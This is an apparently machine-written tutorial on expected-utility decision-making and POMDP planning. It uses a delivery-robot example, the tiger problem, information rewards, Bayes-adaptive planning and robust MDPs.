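# How expected-utility agents decide under uncertainty about the world, their own abilities and their information

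## Expected-utility agents and the uncertainties they face

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when results are uncertain. For each option, an agent (a person, a company, a machine) weights the value of each possible result by how likely it is, then takes the option with the highest weighted average. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, and mathematicians and statisticians gave it axioms in the 1940s and 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to pursue whatever aims one has. Designers of robots and planning software also use it. The theory's weak point is its dependence on probabilities, because an agent can follow it exactly and still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. They can be wrong for different reasons.

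### The parts of a decision

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explained states, actions and outcomes with the example of an omelet. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, still whole, is either good or rotten. Those two possibilities are the states, which are descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. The cook has three possible actions: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. An action and a state together determine an outcome, such as a six-egg omelet, or no omelet and five good eggs ruined. The only reason to use the saucer is to learn whether the egg is good, and the cook then has to wash it.

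To these the theory adds two sets of numbers. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. A belief is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible states. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all possible outcomes *o*,

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is its utility. When action and state settle the outcome between them, P(*o* | *a*) is just the total probability of the states in which *a* leads to *o*. The agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, or any one of them if several tie. (Philosophers disagree about how to read "if the agent takes action *a*" where the choice is itself evidence about the state. Where it is not, as in the example below, the rival readings agree.)

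For example, a delivery robot might have to take a parcel to the far side of a river by one of two routes. The short route climbs a ramp and crosses a bridge, while the long route avoids the bridge. The bridge is already open or closed when the robot sets out, but the robot does not know which, and it assigns a probability of 0.8 to "open".

| | Bridge open (0.8) | Bridge closed (0.2) | Expected utility |
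|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 100 | −100 | 60 |
| Long route | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The short route has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60. This is higher than the alternative's 40, so the robot heads for the bridge. If its belief is right, it will find the bridge closed on one trip in five, and those failures alone would not show that it had decided badly. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is open, the short route is worth 200*p* − 100, which equals 40 when *p* is 0.7. The short route is therefore the better choice as long as *p* is above 0.7, which is 0.1 below the robot's estimate.

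Utilities need not be sums of money, but the sizes of the gaps between them must be meaningful, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on expected utility, in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

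Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* gives a way to measure the gaps. Someone might prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out how coffee compares with the other two, we can offer them a choice between a cup of coffee and a gamble that yields tea or milk, and vary the odds until they are indifferent. Similarly, the robot's 40 means that the long route is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 100 and a 0.3 chance of −100, which is why 0.7 was the break-even point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.

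### Why anyone should follow the rule

A normative theory concerns how an agent ought to decide given its beliefs and aims, whereas a descriptive theory concerns how agents do decide. Expected utility theory has well-known failings as a description of people, who, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, overlook options, forget things and are bad at maths. The textbook also explains that the rule specifies which action to take but not how the agent finds it, so a habit that reliably leads to the best action satisfies the rule as well as a calculation does.

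The main normative argument rests on two representation theorems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences over lotteries and has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them (independence). An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The lotteries specify the probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took to be long-run frequencies.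 Savage's theorem does not need probabilities to be given. His agent ranks acts, which assign outcomes to states, and if the ranking obeys his axioms, it determines both a utility function and a single probability function. The agent must, however, rank even acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

Not everyone accepts the axioms. Maurice Allais found that many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so the independence axiom rules out this combination of preferences. Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais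 in Paris, and revised them when this was pointed out. Others have taken the same answers as evidence against the axiom. Another objection is that an agent whose choices fit some pair of probability and utility functions need not really have those beliefs and values. This objection is weaker for a robot whose designers programmed the numbers in.

A simpler argument for maximizing expected utility relies on repetition. Over many independent trials, the average utility per trial will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. Critics reply that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times in their lives. The argument suits a delivery robot better, since the robot makes its trip many times. But the trips aren't fully independent, because a bridge closed for repairs on Monday will probably be closed on Tuesday.

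### Where the probabilities come from

When new evidence arrives, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(E | F) = P(F | E) × P(E) / P(F).

In Binmore's example, Alice wins if a fair die shows three or less (E), and she learns that it shows an odd number (F). Before she learned this, her probability of winning, P(E), was 1/2. Two of the three winning numbers are odd, so P(F | E) is 2/3, and P(F) is 1/2. Her new probability of winning is 2/3 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. Counting gives the same answer, since she wins on two of the three odd numbers, 1 and 3.

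The starting probabilities are obvious for a die but not for a bridge, and neither theorem supplies them. Binmore argues that Savage's axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another, not that the probabilities be accurate. Suppose the bridge is open on half of all days. A robot that continues to believe the probability is 0.8 violates no axiom. It expects to earn 60 per trip by taking the bridge but averages 0, when the long route would have earned it 40 every time.

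Savage had a view on how an agent should arrive at its starting beliefs, but he kept it out of the formal theory. On Binmore's reading, the agent should imagine every piece of news it might receive, ask what it would then believe, and adjust its snap judgements until they are all consistent. That is possible only in what Savage called a small world, and he thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else. *Making decisions in large worlds* cites the two proverbs he used to explain the difference. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, while in a large one some bridges cannot be crossed until one comes to them. Binmore keeps the theory as a modelling tool, arguably as good as any available, but drops the claim that it is the only rational way to decide in all situations. That seems the right status for it in engineering, where a robot's designer specifies a small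 world and hopes that nothing important lies outside it.

The robot's model has to be small. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that a full set of beliefs about just 50 yes-or-no propositions takes 2<sup>50</sup> probabilities, over a thousand trillion. Every practical system therefore has to simplify, and each simplification can make the robot's model differ from the actual river and bridge.

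### Where the 60 can be wrong

The first possible source of error is the world model, the agent's account of which states are possible and how its actions change them. The robot's model has two states and one adjustable number, the probability that the bridge is open. If the true probability is 0.65, the short route is worth 30 and the robot should have gone round. The error is worse if the bridge is open to pedestrians but shut to anything on wheels. The model is then misspecified, because it has no such state and no value of its one number can make it right. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) studies information-seeking agents in a cooperative version of Battleship. Its agents use a world model that people can write by hand for such a game, but in more general settings the agent may have to learn one.

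The robot may also be wrong about its own abilities. The calculation assumes that the parcel arrives whenever the bridge is open, but the robot must also climb a ramp. Let *c* be the robot's capability estimate, its probability of getting up the ramp if it tries, and suppose that a failed climb has the same utility as a closed bridge. The short route is then worth 160*c* − 100. The figure of 60 assumes that *c* is 1. The two routes are equally good when *c* is 0.875. At 0.85 the short route is worth 36 and the long one 40, so a robot that overlooked its 15% chance of failing the climb would choose the wrong route even if its belief about the bridge were accurate.

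The robot also relies on a camera for information about the bridge. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Collaboration* (Oliehoek and Visser, 2010) distinguishes two faults in sensors. A noisy sensor sometimes gives a false reading, while a limited one cannot tell certain states apart at all, as when a camera has the barrier in view but not the missing planks behind it. In either case the robot observes the state imperfectly, and the standard model for planning under that condition is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The key property of any information source, whether a camera, a database or a human dispatcher, is its reliability, or how strongly its reports depend on the truth. If the lens is so dirty that the camera shows "open" in both states, its reports should not change the robot's belief.

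These three faults can produce the same symptom, a robot that expects 60 and gets less, but they need different repairs. More traffic records would improve the robot's model but not its ability to climb the ramp, and practice climbs would not improve its camera. Accounts of uncertainty in AI agents often fail to separate such problems. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, noisy or incomplete observations and the limits of the agent's own components as sources of uncertainty. In one of its examples, an agent told to clean a soap bar picks up a soap bottle, finds that its confidence in the action is only 10%, and asks the user. Asking is sensible there, but the 10% alone does not show whether the agent misperceived the object, which it could correct by looking again, or the request was unclear, which only the user can resolve.

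Uncertainty about what the user wants is separate because it concerns the utilities, not the probabilities. The figures 100, −100 and 40 are the robot's estimates of the user's values. If the user hardly minds delay, so that the long route is really worth more than 60, the short route is a mistake even if the robot's model has no errors, its grip on the ramp is reliable and its lens is clean. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes assistance games, which include this uncertainty in the model. The person and the robot share the person's reward function, which the robot does not fully know at the start, so the person's actions are evidence of what they value.

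This uncertainty gives a robot a reason to ask questions. It also affects when the robot should defer to a person, which means leaving them a decision it could have made itself. In the model of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot is unsure of their utility, and never optimal if the person's rationality is limited and the robot is certain of their utility.

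### Ignorance and chance

Any of these uncertainties can come from ignorance of a fact that already holds, which an observation can remove, or from chance, which no observation made before the decision can remove. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric. The robot's uncertainty about the bridge in the example is ignorance, since looking at the bridge would resolve it. If the bridge were instead a drawbridge that rose at random for passing ships, with a 0.2 chance of being up when the robot arrived, the short route would still be worth 60 and the robot would still take it. But a perfect photograph taken at departure would no longer help the robot choose, so the value of information (the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of now) would be zero. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proposes treating the reduction of uncertainty as a decision problem in its own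 right, with agents that ask questions, query sensors or explore. Such an agent has to know which part of its uncertainty can be reduced.

*Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) uses the term "irreducible uncertainty" for total ignorance that no amount of data could cure. This is the fifth level of a five-level scale, which is finer than the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Known chance is on the second level, so a fair coin toss is far from irreducible on this scale, although nobody can find out in advance how the coin will land.

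Agents often have to guess the odds, and the expected-utility rule gives a guessed probability the same weight as a well-supported one. The short route is worth 60 whether its probability of 0.8 comes from a thousand days of records or from a guess. Many people do not choose that way. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference requires green to be less likely than red, and the second requires it to be more likely, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Defenders of the rule can call this a mistake, or a taste for known odds. For the robot, the difference matters when new evidence arrives. One closed day should barely shift the 0.8 that came from the records, but it should shift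 the guess a good deal.

On the ramp, the robot is uncertain about both its success rate and the outcome of each climb. If whether a wheel grips or slips is partly luck, a hundred practice climbs will bring the robot's capability estimate close to its true success rate, but it still won't know whether the next climb will fail.

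## Planning when the state of the world is hidden

So far the delivery robot has made a single choice, at the depot. On a real trip it could also drive to a spot with a view of the bridge and look before choosing a route. Each step of such a plan changes what the robot knows, where it is, or both. This kind of planning calls for a POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research to planning in AI.

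### What a POMDP contains

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that always sees the current state. Its actions may have uncertain effects, but the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) works the same way, except that the agent can't see the state and gets only observations that depend on it.

| Component | Meaning | For the delivery robot |
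|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | The ways the world may be | Where the robot is, and whether the bridge is open |
| Actions, *A* | What the agent can do | Take the short route, take the long route, look at the bridge |
| Transitions, T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | Probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | Driving moves the robot, while looking leaves the bridge as it was |
| Observations, *Ω* | What the agent may perceive | A camera report of "open" or "closed" |
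| Observation probabilities, O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) | Probability of observation *o* after action *a* leads to *s′* | The reliability of the camera |
| Rewards, R(*s*, *a*) | Gain or cost of one action in one state | 100, −100 or 40 for the routes, and a small cost for looking |
| Starting belief, *b*<sub>0</sub> | Probabilities of the states at the outset | 0.8 that the bridge is open |

The last two parts of the model are the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has and may be infinite, and the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of its discounted rewards. Discounting has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ that the task ends after each step.

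A POMDP has no special category for actions that gather information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, nearly every action both changes the world and provides information. Stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and a robot that drives forward may learn that it is in a dead end when it crashes. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down at a junction without signals, partly to find out what the pedestrians intend.

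### Why the belief is enough

A robot that responded only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It could instead work out its most likely location and act on that, but then it would ignore its own doubt. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, for instance, and have no idea which. A POMDP agent therefore keeps the full set of probabilities. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it replaces its belief *b* with a new belief *b′*:

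*b′*(*s′*) = O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *b*, *a*), summed over all states *s*.

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the observation. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with a step added for the effect of the action.

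Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays put if it runs into the end of the row. It starts by assigning a probability of one third to each square other than the goal. After it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns 0.1 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The robot now has a fair idea where it is, even though it has seen only identical squares, because a move east from the second square would probably have taken it to the goal.

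Once the agent has updated its belief, it can forget its past actions and observations. The future depends on the current state and on future actions, so the past matters only for what it reveals about the current state, and the belief already contains that. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore call for the same action. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The belief is also convenient to work with because it always has one number per state, while the history grows with every step. This argument assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the agent may have discarded the observations that would have revealed the error.

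### Looking ahead

Because the belief is a sufficient statistic, an agent can treat it as the state of a new, fully observed problem. Let *V*<sub>t</sub>(*b*) be the most that an agent with belief *b* can expect to earn in *t* more steps. The Bellman equation defines it from the value of having one step fewer:

*V*<sub>t</sub>(*b*) = max over *a* of [ R(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*<sub>t−1</sub>(*b*<sub>*a*,*o*</sub>) ], summed over all observations *o*.

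Here R(*b*, *a*) is the expected reward of the action under the belief, and *b*<sub>*a*,*o*</sub> is the agent's belief after it does *a* and observes *o*. With no steps left, the value is zero. A planner can work backwards from the last step, and choosing the best action at each belief gives the optimal policy. With an infinite horizon there is no last step, so the same function *V* appears on both sides of the equation and a single policy works for every step.

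The agent cannot raise its expected reward just by believing that it is in a good state, although it may look as though it can. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief comes from a correct model by Bayes' rule, so the expected reward is the true one.

The optimal value is a convex function of the agent's belief, meaning that its graph bends upwards. When the robot has one decision left, the value of the short route rises in a straight line with *p*, the probability that the bridge is open, while the value of the long route stays at 40. The optimal value is the higher of the two, so it is flat up to *p* = 0.7 and then rises. Longer plans also give straight lines. A fixed plan, including its branches for each observation, has a fixed value in each state, so its value under a belief is a weighted average of those values. The highest of several straight lines always forms a convex curve.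 *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Sondik with proving that each Bellman step preserves this shape and needs only finitely many lines. With an infinite horizon, the curve is still convex but may need infinitely many lines.

Value tends to be low when the agent is unsure of the state and can't fit its action to it, and higher when the agent is nearly certain. An observation moves the agent from its current belief to one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the current one. Because value is a convex function of belief, the average value at those possible beliefs is never below the value at the current belief. A free observation therefore cannot make an agent with a correct model expect to do worse.

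### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example that has since become a standard test. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues.

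At the start, the tiger is behind each door with probability 0.5, so opening either door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

| Agreeing reports | Belief in the reported side | Value of opening the other door |
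|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Suppose the agent has three steps and does not discount. On the last step, it should open a door if its belief is 0.97, for an expected reward of 6.68, and otherwise listen, because −1 is then the smallest expected loss available. One step earlier, the agent has heard one report. A second report will agree with the first with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so listening again is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.72. The first listen is therefore worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72, while opening a door immediately would give an expected total of −47.

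The reward function does not reward the agent for gaining information, and it gives −1 each time the agent listens. If the reports were pure noise, the agent could do no better than to listen three times, for a total of −3. Informative reports add 5.72 to this total through the second term of the Bellman equation, because a better belief leads to a better choice of door later.

When the game goes on indefinitely with discounting and the agent starts with no reason to favor either door, the best policy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead, then open the other door. Conflicting reports cancel out, so the agent only has to track the difference. If listening is right just 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. *Convex Is Back* (2025) expresses the same kind of policy as a threshold on the belief. If the agent could open only one door and had unlimited time without discounting,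 it should wait for a lead of three, which is worth about 5.2, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. In the repeated game, the extra listening isn't worth the delay to the next prize.

### How hard it is to solve

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* showed that hiding the state generally makes planning much harder. If the agent can see the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent can't see the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. According to the paper, such a problem is even less likely to have a fast solution than the NP-complete problems, the usual benchmark of difficulty.

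Even a nearly optimal policy can be hard to find. According to *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes Modeled As Generators* (2009), no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come within a fixed margin of the best history-dependent policy, even over a finite horizon, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time (P = PSPACE). If plans can be any length, no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) attributes this to the fact that a finite number of states still allows infinitely many beliefs, and the agent may have to search infinitely many plans. Discounting helps because it gives little weight to rewards far in the future. Kaelbling and colleagues note that, with discounting, a policy for a long enough finite horizon comes as close as desired to the infinite-horizon optimum,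 though it may take impossibly long to compute.

These are worst-case results. Real problems often have structure that a planner can exploit, and the main methods differ in what they give up to do so.

Exact methods work backwards through the Bellman equation and keep every straight line that is best for some belief. The resulting policy is optimal for every belief, and the agent only has to look up its action. But the number of candidate plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. By the formula in Lauri and colleagues, the tiger problem has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Most plans are never the best choice, and pruning leaves just five of the 27 two-step plans. Even with pruning, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and Lauri and colleagues put the limit for exact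 methods at a few dozen states.

Point-based methods limit computation by keeping one line for each belief in a chosen sample. They suit tasks such as grasping, where a sensible robot will hold only a small fraction of the possible beliefs. Since each line extends across all beliefs, the planner can also estimate expected utility for beliefs outside the sample. The error depends on how densely the sample covers the space of beliefs.

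Online tree search plans from the current belief and replans after every observation, instead of computing a complete policy. A full tree grows by a factor of six per step in the tiger problem (three actions times two observations), so modern planners sample it. POMCP draws possible states from the belief, simulates what would follow, and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look best so far. It needs only a simulator, not explicit probabilities, and it can find very long plans. However, it can get stuck deep in a branch that only looked promising at first. DESPOT builds its tree only from a set of random scenarios fixed in advance. It is less greedy than POMCP, so it avoids some of these mistakes, but it also concentrates less on good branches.

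QMDP is the cheapest of these methods. It solves the problem as if the state were visible, then averages the results over the current belief:

value of *a* = Σ *b*(*s*) Q<sub>MDP</sub>(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s*,

where Q<sub>MDP</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards with full sight. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, whichever action that is. Looking therefore gets no more credit than any other action for what it reveals. QMDP is a reasonable choice where the agent will learn what it needs in the ordinary course of its work, and a bad one where it has to go out of its way to find out.

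Engineers can also make the problem smaller. Lauri and colleagues describe a package-delivery drone that uses a planner to choose waypoints and a simpler controller to fly between them.

### How a poor approximation shows

An agent that acts too soon may be planning as if its best guess were certain. In the tiger problem, such an agent would open a door after a single report, at an expected loss of 6.5.

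QMDP can also fail by waiting forever. It happens to do well on the original tiger problem because listening has the smallest penalty of the available actions, so it listens until its belief passes 0.9, which takes a lead of two. (At 65% accuracy it opens a door at a lead of four, one report too early.) But if there is a fourth action, "wait", that has no penalty and reveals nothing, QMDP never listens. It values every action as if the tiger's location will be known afterward, so it ranks waiting above listening, which has a penalty of 1. Waiting leaves its belief unchanged, so it makes the same choice at every step.

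Too short a look-ahead can have a similar effect. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two or three steps left and no discounting, the best first action in the tiger problem is to listen, whatever the agent believes. With two steps, the agent can listen once and open one door, and it does better to listen first. An agent that looks two steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again will therefore keep listening and never open a door. Looking four steps ahead avoids this, because the agent then has time to open a door and try for another prize.

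Planners that rely on samples can miss a danger. If the delivery robot's planner drew only five states from its belief, there would be a 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, chance that the bridge was open in all five. The short route would then appear to be worth 100 instead of 60. Such a robot may also make different choices from the same belief.

A wrong world model can produce many of these symptoms, so it helps to rerun the planner with more samples or a longer look-ahead. If the behaviour changes, the approximation was at least part of the problem; if not, the model is more likely the cause. On small problems, a designer can compare the agent's policy with the known optimal one. *Convex Is Back*, which applies deep reinforcement learning to planning over beliefs, measures how far the two diverge in the tiger problem at several levels of listening accuracy.

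### Rewarding information directly

Rewarding a robot for making observations is usually the wrong way to fix one that seldom looks before it acts, if it has an ordinary task such as delivering parcels. A sound planner already values an observation by how much it helps with the task. A separate reward for information can make sense when the system's purpose is to gather information. Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, give the example of a patrol robot that is rewarded for being in the same room as an intruder. Once it has searched every room but one, it can infer where the intruder is, but it gets no reward until it goes there. That trip is unnecessary if the guards only need to know the location. Spaan, Veiga and Lima (2015), in *Decision-theoretic Planning under Uncertainty with Information Rewards for Active Cooperative Perception*, write that the value of information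 in surveillance is hard to quantify and therefore hard to express through a task reward.

The ρ-POMDP makes the reward depend on the belief itself. One common choice is

ρ(*b*) = log<sub>2</sub> |*S*| + Σ *b*(*s*) log<sub>2</sub> *b*(*s*), summed over all states *s*,

where |*S*| is the number of states. With two states this is 0 when they are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. The drawback is that the reward is now a curve, and many solvers depend on straight lines, so designers often approximate the curve with tangents.

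POMDP-IR, the framework of Spaan and colleagues, stays within the standard model. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and may also predict some feature of the world. For instance, a designer could set the reward at 1 for a correct prediction and −9 for a wrong one. If the agent assigns probability *b* to its prediction being correct, the expected reward is 10*b* − 9, which is positive only when *b* is above 0.9. Veiga and Renoux report a proof that each of the two models can be converted into the other. They also describe mixed rewards, a weighted sum of task reward and information reward, as the most suitable form for real applications, because sensing uses energy and time.

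Any such mixture risks making the agent gather information for its own sake. Suppose the designer of the tiger problem adds a bonus of 5 × ρ(*b*) at every step. An agent that is nearly certain where the tiger is can collect almost 5 per step by continuing to listen, for a net gain of almost 4. Opening a door would give a one-time reward of about 10, but it would also send the tiger to a random side and cut the bonus to zero. The agent would then have to listen again to regain near-certainty. Over a long run, any rule for opening doors earns less than never opening one, so the agent never opens a door, even though it almost always knows where the prize is.

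A smaller weight on the bonus would avoid this, but the right weight depends on all the other rewards and can be hard to guess. It is safer to reward increases in certainty, and penalize decreases at the same rate, than to reward the level of certainty. Without discounting, these rewards and penalties add up to the difference between final and initial certainty, however long the agent listens, so it gains nothing by continuing to listen after it has found the tiger.

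## Allowing for errors in the world model

A POMDP planner assumes its transition and observation probabilities are correct, but the designers who supplied them may have been wrong. The problem is easiest to handle when the model has the right form and only the value of a parameter is unknown. It is harder when the robot can trust only a range for that value, and hardest when something happens that the model does not include as a possibility.

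### Unknown numbers in a model of the right form

Suppose the bridge is open each day with a fixed probability θ, independently of other days, and the robot doesn't know θ. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then reads in a log that the bridge was open on 8 of the last 10 days. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each value of θ becomes proportional to θ<sup>8</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>2</sup>. The mean of that distribution is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, and for a single trip only the mean matters. The short route is therefore worth 200 × 0.75 − 100 = 50, which is less than the 60 we would get by using the raw frequency of 0.8 but still more than 40.

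Over several trips the mean is not enough, because the robot can learn about θ as it goes. Bayes-adaptive planning handles this by treating θ as an unchanging part of the hidden state and each open or closed day as an observation of it. Michael Duff developed methods for solving such problems in his 2002 doctoral thesis. Stéphane Ross and colleagues later extended the approach to POMDPs. An agent in a POMDP can't see the state, so it can't be sure which transition just occurred and needs a joint belief about states and probabilities.

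*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) pairs the current state with the whole history of actions and states. The dynamics of this enlarged problem are known, even though the original dynamics are not, because the history determines the agent's belief about the original dynamics, and that belief determines the probability of each next state. In principle, an ordinary planner can then solve the problem.

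Exploration follows from this without a bonus for curiosity. Suppose the log covers a single day, on which the bridge was open, and the robot can learn more only by driving to the bridge. Its estimate of θ is 2/3, so the short route is worth 33.3, against 40 for the long one, and a robot with one trip to make should go round. With two trips left, trying the bridge first and going round twice are both worth 80. With three, trying the bridge first is worth 130, against 120 for going round every time. If the bridge is open, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the robot tries the bridge again; if it is closed, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the robot goes round from then on. The first trip to the bridge is worth 6.7 less in expectation than going round, but what the robot learns from it improves its later choices by more than that.

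A log with 7 open days out of 10 gives the same estimate of 2/3, but one more open day would raise it only to 0.692, still below the break-even point of 0.7. Trying the bridge first is then worth about 114 over three trips, and the robot should go round. So exploring can be justified when a probability is a guess, even if it would not be when the same probability is well supported.

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is intractable for all but small problems because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. Guez and colleagues therefore built BAMCP, a relative of the POMCP planner. Before each simulated run, it draws one complete set of transition probabilities from the current belief and treats them as true for that run. This avoids applying Bayes' rule at every simulated step. Averaging over many runs estimates each action's value under the whole belief. A simpler method, Thompson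 sampling, draws one model and follows the best plan for it. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains that BAMCP can plan less myopically because it combines many samples in one search tree. On a standard maze problem, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965, compared with 818 for the best older method. With enough simulations, it converges to the best policy for the agent's prior, but that policy may perform poorly in the world if the prior is bad.

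### Trusting only a range

The robot's designers may have no prior they believe in. Perhaps they can say only that the bridge is open with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. A robust Markov decision process gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities, 𝒫(*s*, *a*), and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

*V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) = max over *a* of min over P in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′*) *V*<sub>t−1</sub>(*s′*) ], summed over all next states *s′*.

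The robust Bellman equation adds an opponent who picks the least favorable probabilities after the agent picks its action. Over the allowed range of probabilities, the short route is worth between 20 and 80. Its worst case of 20 is below the long route's value of 40, so the robot takes the long route.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming still hold if the sets are "rectangular", meaning that the opponent's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choice at another. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, describe a robust algorithm that adds little computation and has the same worst-case complexity as the original Bellman recursion.

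The main argument for this kind of caution is that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, and Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that estimates of these are often far from accurate. The robot's estimate of 0.75, from ten days of records, is only 0.05 above the point at which it should change its route. The range can also come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown numbers with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. For the log with 8 open days in 10, the middle 90% of the robot's belief runs from about 0.53 to 0.92, and the worst case for the bridge is worth 6. With 800 open days in 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.78 and 0.82 and the worst case rises to 56, so even a cautious robot takes the bridge.

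However, the rule considers only the unfavorable end of the range. If all values between 0.6 and 0.9 are equally likely, the bridge is worth 50, and the cautious robot gives up 10 on every trip. Raising the lower end to 0.71 would reverse its decision, although that end may have the least evidence behind it. Rectangular sets can also combine worst cases that cannot both be true. Suppose the robot plans to go out over the bridge and return by a ferry that runs only when the bridge is closed. The rule uses a 0.6 chance of an open bridge and a 0.1 chance of a ferry, which no single probability allows. A robot that always goes round also never sees the bridge, so its range never narrows unless someone else keeps a log.

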